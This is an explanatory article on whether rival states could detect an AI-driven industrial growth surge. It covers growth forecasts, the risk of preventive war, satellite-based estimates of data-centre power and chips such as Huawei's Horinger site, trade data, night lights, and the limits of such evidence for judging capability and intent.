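# Visibility of an AI growth surge and the timing of rivals' responses

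## What an AI growth surge is and why its visibility matters

An AI growth surge is a period in which artificial intelligence makes one country's output and industrial capacity grow far faster than its rivals'. No country has yet gone through one. The idea comes from a small body of work, most of it written since 2024, on what would follow if machines could do nearly all the work people do now, including building more machines. The leader is the country whose economy is surging, and a rival is a country that fears being left behind. Most writers use the United States and China as the leader and the rival, in either order.

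Rivals could watch much of a surge as it happens, unlike the development of a secret weapon. A state can develop malicious software or a new way of breaking ciphers inside a few guarded buildings, and its enemies may not learn of it until the state uses it. But a country that aims to produce several times as much as before has to mine or import more ore, build power stations and factories, and obtain chips to run the AI. Efficiency gains can reduce these needs but are unlikely to eliminate them. Each of these activities leaves a signature, meaning an observable trace such as power use, waste heat, construction or imports.

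The contrast has exceptions. Weapons that need large building works are also hard to hide. Private satellite companies exposed Chinese missile sites, as Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* recounts, and some analysts suspect that Beijing wanted outsiders to find them. The early part of an AI surge, meanwhile, might leave few new traces. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes a software-only version in which AI improves AI programs on existing chips. That could concentrate power in one country, or even one company. A "full-stack" version, in which AI and robots also take over chip production, draws in mining, construction and energy across many countries, and new chip factories currently take years to build.

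### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy's doubling time is the time its output takes to double. If output grows by a fraction g each year, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which works out at 2.3 per cent growth a year. An economy that doubles every year grows at 100 per cent a year.

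Suppose two economies start at the same size, one doubling every 30 years and the other every year. After one year the fast one is nearly twice as large as the slow one. After three years it is about seven and a half times as large, after five years 28 times, and after ten years roughly 800 times. If the fast economy instead started at a tenth of the slow one's size, it would still overtake it in under three and a half years.

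Information also goes out of date sooner when an economy grows faster. Year-old figures would show the fast economy at half its true size, while those for the slow economy would be off by about 2 per cent. The response lag is the time from an event to a rival's effective response, including the time the rival takes to detect the event, interpret it, decide and act. The rival's warning time is any time left after that in which it can still affect the outcome.

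### How a surge might unfold

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give the most detailed account of the physical side in *The Industrial Explosion*, also published by Forethought. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. They use "industrial explosion" to mean accelerating growth in physical production that results when AI-directed machines build more machines.

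Davidson and Hadshar expect an intelligence explosion to start before an industrial one. An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that results when AI does the research that improves AI. It overlaps with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Desk work is easier to automate than manual work because it leaves more data to learn from and avoids the frictions of the physical world. The software loop is also faster. The computation that a dollar of AI chips buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, whereas Davidson and Hadshar guess at a doubling time of one to four years for robots. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as its training ends, but producing the first million or so humanoid robots would take years after somebody perfected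 one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts a "technology explosion" between the intelligence and industrial explosions, a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress that then drives the industrial one.

If this ordering is right, the least visible part of the surge would come first. By the time rivals saw the building sites, the leader would already have very capable AI to direct them.

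Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

In **AI-directed human labour**, people still do the manual work, but AI tells them how. Workers might wear cameras and get advice in real time, while AI redesigns how whole factories run. The estimate is a one-time rise in physical output of about ten times. It multiplies three rough factors: better workers (two times), better-run organisations (three times) and more manual workers, as people who lose desk jobs move into manual work (two times). The first two factors come from the current gap between average and top performers, so the estimate assumes that AI could bring nearly everyone close to the top, which would demand a lot from regulators and workers. This stage needs no advance in robotics, so it could begin early.

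In **fully autonomous robot factories**, robots and other machines replace human hands, and a network of factories can make every part of itself, though no single robot has to copy itself. The speed of growth then depends on how fast the whole stock of machines can double. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that doubling would take around one year with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour.

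**Nanotechnology.** Small things can be quicker to build than large ones, as bacteria show, so there would be an incentive to build ever smaller machines. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. By analogy, the note puts the fastest possible doubling time for machine populations at days or weeks. This is by far the most speculative part, because it uses animal reproduction to estimate the growth of factories that nobody has designed.

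Much of the argument depends on the one-year figure, which Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways. One compares factories' annual output with their value. American manufacturing produces goods each year worth about half of its physical capital, which suggests that this capital could double in two years if all the output went into new capital. Complex factories take time to build, and human labour adds to the cost. But factories without people can run day and night, and better direction by AI might speed things up two to four times. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that doubling would take a year or less.

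The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that worked around the clock at the pace of a very good labourer would do about $240,000 of work a year and cost perhaps $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. Including new factories and the expense of building them in a hurry lengthens that to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human desk work from the robot's price shortens it again to about one. Both methods use present-day prices, which would change a lot if anyone tried to double a country's machines in a year. The estimates can't support much more precision than "around a year, rather than a month or a decade", and Davidson and Hadshar don't claim more than that.

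The growth rate would also keep rising, which economists call superexponential growth. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles, based on how fast costs have fallen in other industries. If it takes three doublings, the first three take about three years and the next three about eighteen months. These estimates leave out resource limits. Davidson and Hadshar guess that shortages will not cap growth, because past shortages have led to substitutes and better mining, but they allow that materials could be a bottleneck along the way. If the leader imports its ore, other countries would control that bottleneck.

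### What economists expect

Most economists who have looked at the question expect far less. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters with proven records and the general public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was American growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in most official projections. In a "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist still expected growth to reach only 3.5 per cent by 2050.

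Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, reports that the 69 economists gave that scenario a 14 per cent chance on average, and that their 80 per cent range for growth within it was 1 to 7 per cent. Some pointed out that electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others wrote that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. The slow construction that holds growth back is also visible to outsiders.

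Economists can make such forecasts without underrating AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and they show that a textbook growth model produces explosive growth once machines replace labour. They still consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. They argue that explosive growth requires several conditions to hold at once: automation must spread quickly through the whole economy, people must keep spending heavily on the goods that machines make, no scarce physical input can limit production, and somebody must buy the output and invest in producing more. They have bet that American growth per head will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

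Figures from inside the AI companies are higher. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, for growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's institute, presents a model in which growth reaches 15 per cent by 2030 only in the scenario labelled extreme, where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. The table converts these rates into doubling times and shows the effect of each if it lasted ten years.

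| Estimate | Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent norm (Forethought) | 2.3% | 30 years | 1.3 times |
| Economists' median, rapid AI progress (Karger and colleagues) | 3.5% | 20 years | 1.4 times |
| Top of the suggested baseline (Moll and Imas) | 5% | 14 years | 1.6 times |
| Extreme scenario (Korinek and colleagues) | 15% | 5 years | 4 times |
| Early robot factories (Davidson and Hadshar) | 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

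The last row counts robots and similar machines, while the others count GDP, which explains part of the disagreement. GDP includes haircuts, rents and hospital care, so a country's capacity to make steel, chips and drones could multiply while its GDP rose much more slowly. Worried military planners would care more about the drones than about GDP. Davidson and Hadshar also note that early on, there would be too few robots relative to human workers for the robots' doubling time to determine how fast industry as a whole grows.

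Faster AI progress since the survey closed does not settle whether yearly doubling will happen either, because Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will come. On current evidence, yearly doubling is a serious possibility but not the expected case. Rivals would face the problem even if growth were much slower. If the leader grew at 15 per cent a year and a rival at 3 per cent, the leader's economy would triple in size relative to the rival's in a decade.

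### Decisive advantage and preventive war

Rivals would worry less about the leader's wealth than about the decisive advantage it could buy, meaning a lead so large that rivals can no longer contest it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older term, "decisive strategic advantage", requires more: enough superiority for "complete world domination". The usual route to either is military. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay on AI and national security, uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example. The American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000, with technology that was better than Iraq's but not unfathomable.

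Forethought describes an economic route on which the leader outgrows everyone else without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the 80,000 Hours interviewers drew the same outcome from Shulman's arguments: countries that delay would face rivals whose economies become 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as large as their own. But Forethought's analysis sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, which would be a real option for a government that was falling behind.

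A government starts a pre-emptive war because it thinks an attack is imminent, for example when it sees a rival's bombers fuelling on the runway. It starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger, because it expects to do worse in a later war or negotiation. It may do so even if it accepts that nobody plans to attack it this year. Robot factories and power stations are poor evidence of an imminent attack, so a war over a growth surge would most likely be preventive.

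There are two opposed views of what visibility does. One is that it gives rivals time to respond. A rival that sees the leader building power stations may still be able to copy the technology, find partners or ask for terms. The leader knows it cannot finish in secret, so it has a reason to offer terms. Even a rival that decides to wait can keep checking whether waiting is still safe.

The other view is that the same sightings tell a rival that it must act before it is too late. Talks may not help, because a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so rivals who expect to become weaker have little reason to rely on its promises. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks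 of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the conditions that push states towards striking first. In the later version, published by the research institute RAND and quoted in the newsletter Import AI, they judge a preventive attack most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", above all if those leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. A government might doubt all of this while the only evidence is a forecast, but find it much harder to doubt once its satellites have photographed the factories.

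## What outsiders can see: power, construction, heat and trade

Data centres are one part of what an AI growth surge would need, and outsiders can already watch companies building them very quickly and mostly in the open. Five large technology companies made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, expected that figure to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026, to more than $700 billion. Most of the money goes on data centres, and it now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026). A government that wanted secrecy would build differently, so the methods below work better on these sites than they would on hidden ones.

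### Electricity

AI chips run day and night, so a data centre draws a large, almost constant load, while an office or a shopping centre uses much less power at night. A utility can look for that pattern in its meter readings. It would get some false alarms, since cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. A foreign government would need the utility's cooperation, or a spy, to see the readings.

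National totals are much easier to get, and many countries publish them monthly, but they lack detail. The IEA found that data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while world demand grew by 3 per cent. Use by AI-focused data centres rose 50 per cent, according to Enlit, an energy trade publication. But the IEA expects data centres to use only about 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030, or 950 terawatt-hours. That is an average of 108 gigawatts (GW), slightly more than Japan uses now. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In November 2026 the agency still warned that data centres' energy demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

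The IEA expects data centres to cause nearly half of the rise in American electricity use between now and 2030. A foreign analyst who had only the national total could attribute much of that rise to electric cars or hot summers. A surge across the whole of industry would be much harder to attribute to such causes. If a country doubled its output in a year and used a fifth less electricity per unit, its electricity consumption would rise by 60 per cent. At the height of China's industrial boom in the early 2000s, its electricity consumption grew by about 15 per cent a year.

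Power equipment has to be in place before the chips can run, so outsiders may see it first. A data centre needs a substation nearby, and a new transmission line needs a cleared strip of land and a row of pylons. Substations and lines show up in satellite images and usually in planning records. Some American grid operators also announce large new customers, but outsiders can't tell from any of this what the power is for.

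Some developers generate their own power instead of waiting for the grid. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, depends on gas turbines that Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, installed across the state border in Mississippi. A rival who watched only the Tennessee grid would have missed them. Campaign groups believed there were 33 turbines when they sued the company in April 2026, and the state regulator then confirmed 46 temporary ones. Cleanview, a market-data firm, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May, which it could do without anyone's permission and without relying on anyone to report honestly. The three counts cover different dates and perhaps different types of turbine.

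Electricity use is a good guide to how much hardware a country runs, but not to what that hardware achieves. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases of AI hardware, found in *AI data centers* that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. At those rates, the largest site's power grows 2.3-fold in a year and its computing 3.3-fold. An observer who tracked only megawatts would underestimate the growth in computing by about 30 per cent after one year and by two-thirds after three. Software widens the gap between electricity use and what the hardware achieves, because the electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year.

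### Building works

Construction is the cheapest sign for outsiders to follow. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land every few days, and anyone can download the images free. The images are coarse but good enough to date when a site was cleared and when a roof was closed. For finer detail, Epoch AI buys commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, or pays for a satellite to take new ones, according to its *Methodology*. It doesn't need many of these, and its history of Colossus 2 uses five. A government with its own satellites could photograph a site far more often.

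Construction also lets outsiders date a project's progress. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025. By October the site had 239 MW of computers running, and by June 2026 it had 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. That pace is toward the fast end of the range in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which put the time from the start of construction to 1 GW at between one and 3.6 years.

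Images of a site sometimes contradict its owner's claims. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, despite claims of a gigawatt. Epoch AI's later reconstruction, which shows the site coming close to a gigawatt only in June, supports that report. A rival who believed the claims would have reacted to capacity that didn't exist yet.

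Tracking data centres no longer requires an intelligence agency. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model of data-centre activity that relies partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### Waste heat and cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Satellites can measure this heat, but not well enough to be much use here. Free thermal images from the American Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres wide, so they might show that a large building is warm but not how many megawatts it gives off. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to tell whether a site is running. A foreign rival would need permission to fly drones there, or would have to risk flying them without it.

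The machinery that removes the heat is much more informative. AI servers run so hot that most sites need cooling units on the roof or around the building, and these usually appear from above as boxes with fans on top. Together with rows of backup generators and a substation, they distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They also allow an estimate of the power inside:

IT power = cooling capacity of each unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

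IT power is the power the computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. To estimate each cooling unit's capacity, Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of products and worked out how capacity varies with the type of unit, its floor space, and the number and width of its fans. The whole facility's peak power is IT power multiplied by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or by 1.4 for most others.

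One check used a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and the estimate based on these was 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit document lists the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out at about 212 MW.

Most estimates are less precise. An estimate based only on product specifications could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they fell between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. The group had adjusted its model using some of the same data, so this range probably overstates the model's accuracy. It expects four-fifths of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for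 cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

This is why Epoch AI combines the images with documents. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Developers often install enough of them to power the whole site, though less often at the largest sites. Company reports and stock-market filings sometimes state the power or the number of chips directly. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six separate sources put the power of each building between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on an estimate of 147 MW.

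Cooling equipment also indicates a site's capacity rather than its actual use. The 99 sites in one version of the catalogue could together draw 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand, but Epoch AI notes that such sites typically average 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

### The Horinger estimate

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI in November 2026, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied these methods to one of China's largest AI data centres. Huawei, the country's biggest designer of AI chips, built it at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Nobody outside the company has published a count of the chips there, so Cottier and Bye had to estimate the number, starting from the roofs.

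The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't hold powerful AI chips, which need far more cooling than ordinary servers. That left four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment. The cooling formula gives an estimate of 286 MW for their combined IT power.

Next they had to work out which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are turning because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. By August 2026 three buildings were operating. A local government notice implied that the fourth was complete but not yet running, and Cottier and Bye expected it to open in December.

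The four buildings could support 286 MW if they were full. *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, uses a reported occupancy of about 76 per cent for server racks in the area. At that occupancy, the four buildings come to about 217 MW, in line with the 216 MW that the entry projects once the fourth opens. The three running now come to 170 MW.

The satellite images can't identify the chips, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales. They assumed that chips go into service four months after sale and matched the sales to each building's opening date. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Researchers compare different makes of chip in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would give the same performance. A 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100. The total for Horinger is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with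 a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

Colossus 2 has about 1,112,000, so Horinger has roughly 7 per cent as much computing capacity. The interval for Horinger is wide, but even its upper end is only 13 per cent of Colossus 2. The estimate implies that Horinger had taken 11 per cent of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, which is high for a single site but not implausible. This compares two sites, not two countries, and at least two other Chinese data centres may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

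The type of chip is the least certain part of estimating a rival's AI capacity from above. Horinger has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7 per cent of its computing, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. If Horinger's three running buildings held chips as efficient as Colossus 2's, the same 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the roofs might look the same. The estimate therefore depends on knowing which chips the rival can make or buy.

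### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 MW (10,000 H100-equivalents), or about 1 per cent of the power of Colossus 2. Below that size, a data centre's cooling equipment starts to look like the equipment at other sites.

| IT power | H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
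|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings, rarely small ones |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | 43 per cent of American commercial buildings |

A 10 MW data centre stands out because it produces a lot of heat in a small space. It can fit into 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A 0.1 MW site fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

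Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the detection floor rests on one piece of open research. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images, and it found every one above 10 MW in his sample. The four it missed drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The floor therefore reflects what one person achieved with public images, and an intelligence agency with better cameras could presumably do better. It also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the data centres. The exact floor matters less for detecting a growth surge than for enforcing a ban on dangerous AI research, because a surge would need thousands of megawatts and a violation of a ban might need very few.

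Outsiders have not yet found many of the AI sites that they could find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's catalogue had located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about three million. Coverage has improved since then. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue held 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the first is based on the number of chips and the second on their performance. Much of the remainder is in places that Epoch AI has not yet examined, including many sites under 100 MW. Some large sites are hard to recognise even though nobody is concealing them. Amazon's standard design, for example, can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

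### Chips and machinery

AI chips are easier to count where they are made than where they end up. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Most of these companies report sales every quarter. Customs offices in many countries publish trade figures monthly, and if a country keeps its imports secret, they still appear in the exporting country's figures.

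Epoch AI calculated from financial reports and analysts' estimates that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). Koopmanschap and Barten found that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its later count to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Somewhere between hundreds of thousands and a few million chips have no known owner. Trade and sales data can therefore reveal a national buildup of millions of chips but could miss a purchase of tens of thousands.

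Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect keeping track of chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, and developers are learning to train one AI system across many separate sites, so the size of a building is becoming a weaker guide to what its owner can do.

The supply chain also limits how much computing capacity a country could be hiding. Memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's output. Epoch AI calculated that even if the company smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia. An analyst who is unsure how much Huawei smuggles can still be fairly sure that it won't match Nvidia that year. Supply-chain limits would be less useful to analysts if a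 country learned to make all the machinery itself, because foreign customs records and suppliers' accounts would then contain much less evidence.

### Spending and official statistics

Publicly traded companies have to publish how much they invest, usually every quarter, and they sometimes disclose much more. SpaceX's filing before its stock-market listing described the first cluster at Colossus 2 as about 110,000 Nvidia processors using about 210 MW, which matched earlier estimates based on the cooling equipment.

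Spending also gives a rough upper limit on construction. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. The $700 billion that the five companies were due to invest in 2026 could therefore pay for about 18 GW if all of it went on such sites. Epoch AI also expected investment by five of the largest data-centre builders to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that invest more than they earn have to borrow or sell shares, and then answer questions from lenders and investors. A state that paid for everything from its own budget could avoid most of this disclosure.

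The buildout is visible in national accounts but not yet dramatic. American investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent before the boom. If industrial capacity doubled every year, almost every series a statistics office publishes would eventually change, from steel output to railway freight. But those figures come out late, and the government that publishes them may have reasons to alter them.

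Officials don't always trust official economic statistics. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the Communist Party's leader in Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made", according to a leaked diplomatic cable. He said he therefore judged the provincial economy by its electricity use, rail freight and bank lending.

### Night lights

Economists have used satellites to check GDP in a similar way, because people use more light as they get richer. Satellites have recorded the world's brightness at night for decades. The older instruments supplied yearly averages with pixels about a kilometre wide. Newer ones take usable images every clear night, with pixels several hundred metres wide.

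*Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) compared night-time light and GDP in 188 countries between 1992 and 2008. When a country's light grew by 10 per cent, its GDP typically grew by about 3 per cent. Light is a noisy measure, so the paper used it to supplement official figures. For countries with poor statistics, it found that the best estimate gives roughly equal weight to the official growth rate and the rate predicted from light. These estimates differed from official growth by up to three percentage points a year.

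In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) used the same kind of data to look for exaggerated growth figures. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies did, and the gap was larger where governments had a stronger incentive to exaggerate. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 5 per cent would be reported as 6.75 per cent.

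A leader in an AI surge might understate its growth to avoid alarming its rivals. Bright night lights alongside modest official figures would be a reason for suspicion. But night lights are a much better measure of ordinary growth than of a surge. Taken literally, the ratio that Henderson, Storeygard and Weil found would mean that a country had to become ten times as bright before its GDP doubled, which nobody would expect of a data-centre boom. Data centres give off little light for the money they cost, and robots can work in the dark. Night lights would be most useful for spotting new workers' towns, ports and industrial districts in previously empty places.

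### What robots and factories would add

Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages of industrial growth. The stage in which AI directs human workers might need few new buildings at first, because existing factories would produce more. Analysts looking for construction in satellite images could miss much of the change, but power use, freight and imports of raw materials would rise with output. Blast furnaces and cement kilns run hot enough for thermal satellites to detect, so analysts could track which ones were working from week to week. Most large cargo ships broadcast their position, so analysts could also see a jump in ore deliveries before the customs figures come out.

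Robot factories would add mines, smelters, machine-tool plants and warehouses to this list, along with the power stations and lines to supply them. The robots would be harder to notice. Davidson and Hadshar assume a price of about $100,000 per humanoid robot, so a million would cost $100 billion, a quarter of what five technology companies invested in 2025. If each weighed 70 kilograms, like a person, a million would weigh 70,000 tonnes, while the world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. Even a billion robots would weigh only about 4 per cent as much as one year's steel. Outsiders tracking bulk materials would therefore detect the robots mainly through what they built.

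Specialised parts are a better early sign. A humanoid robot needs dozens of small motors, most of them with rare-earth magnets, plus precision gears, sensors and batteries. The markets for some of these parts are small enough that orders for a few million robots would raise prices and fill suppliers' order books. Industry bodies such as the International Federation of Robotics also count new robots each year, but they depend on manufacturers to report sales.

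Outsiders would find factories and other construction harder to interpret than data centres. Epoch AI can recognise an AI data centre from a few external features, but a plant that makes robots looks much like one that makes cars or washing machines, and a car factory could switch to making robots without changing its exterior. A rival might see a lot of construction without knowing whether the cause was an AI surge, a housing boom or a government stimulus programme.

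How much a rival could learn from the parts trade would also depend on which country led the surge. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets. If the United States led and still bought magnets from China, Chinese suppliers would see the orders. If China led, most of that trade would stay inside its borders, and outsiders would have to rely more on satellite images and China's ore imports.

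## What physical evidence does not reveal

Satellite images and trade data mostly show capacity, which is how much hardware and plant the leader has. They show much less about capability (what the leader can do with the equipment, such as how good an AI system it can train), use (what the equipment is doing now) and intent (what the leader plans to do later). A rival with perfect satellite images and complete customs records would know how many power stations, data centres and factories the leader had, but much less about what they could do or why the leader had built them.

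### Capacity, capability, use and intent

Even estimates of power capacity can have wide margins. For Colossus, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, Epoch AI's method gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists, while the published figure was 300 MW. Images taken before a building gets its roof can show where the computer racks will stand, but later images don't show which chips the racks contain.

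Capability is harder to judge because two countries with the same hardware can get very different AI from it. Better algorithms do more with the same chips. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a model can also gain new abilities without another training run by reasoning longer about each answer. Even accurate chip totals may not show which country will train the better model, because that also depends on how each country distributes its chips. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. He thought these totals mattered less than whether China could concentrate enough chips in one laboratory for it to keep up.

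Outsiders can often tell that a building is an AI data centre, but they can't see what its chips are working on. Daley notes that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. He compares it to a fermenter in biotechnology, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The best public evidence about military use comes from paperwork. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that the Chinese military was buying advanced American chips and AI models trained on those chips. Analysts found this by reading thousands of procurement documents from a three-year period, which they could do only because the military had published them.

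The leader can also change the use of a data centre much faster than it can build one. *Plan A* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China agree to slow AI research while continuing to add chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that a government could quickly switch those chips to AI research if the agreement broke down. If the other side took several days to notice, the intelligence explosion might already be over. That assumes an extremely fast explosion, but even a slower one could begin without any new construction.

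Monitoring equipment inside data centres could narrow this gap, but the leader would have to allow it in. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made serious efforts.

Physical evidence does not directly show intent, and public statements are a poor substitute. In April 2025 the company building a large data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were unfinished earlier that month and that steelwork was still going up in August. The announcement was probably publicity or loose wording. National targets are also hard to interpret. Harithas suggests that China's published goal for computing power may have been a feint, ambitious enough to look serious but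 too modest to alarm Washington, though it may also have been a sincere goal. A government can also change its mind after it has built the factories, so a rival that correctly judged the leader's intentions this year could be wrong about them next year.

### The observability critique and the reply

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the fullest case that outsiders will misjudge AI progress. Arnold was criticizing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence strategy whose threats of sabotage can work only if each state knows roughly how far the other's AI has advanced. He was writing about superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain.

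Arnold distinguishes two errors. In a false positive, a state sees a threat that isn't there. American analysts might watch China stockpile advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was actually preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. Washington might then sabotage the project and provoke retaliation. In a false negative, a state misses a real advance, such as a powerful new design for AI models, and does nothing until it is too late. A government that tries harder to avoid one error will usually make more of the other.

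He gives four reasons to expect such errors.

Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It was built with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required. The release shocked financial markets, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Analysts who had correctly counted China's chips could still have underestimated its best model. Rivals learned of the model when they did because DeepSeek chose to publish it, which a secret state project would not do.

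Speed also matters, because deterrence requires a period in which a rival can see a breakthrough coming and still stop it, and fast progress shortens that period. If a government suspects a breakthrough but cannot confirm it, it must either wait for better information or attack based on the information it has. Its opponent knows this and may strike first.

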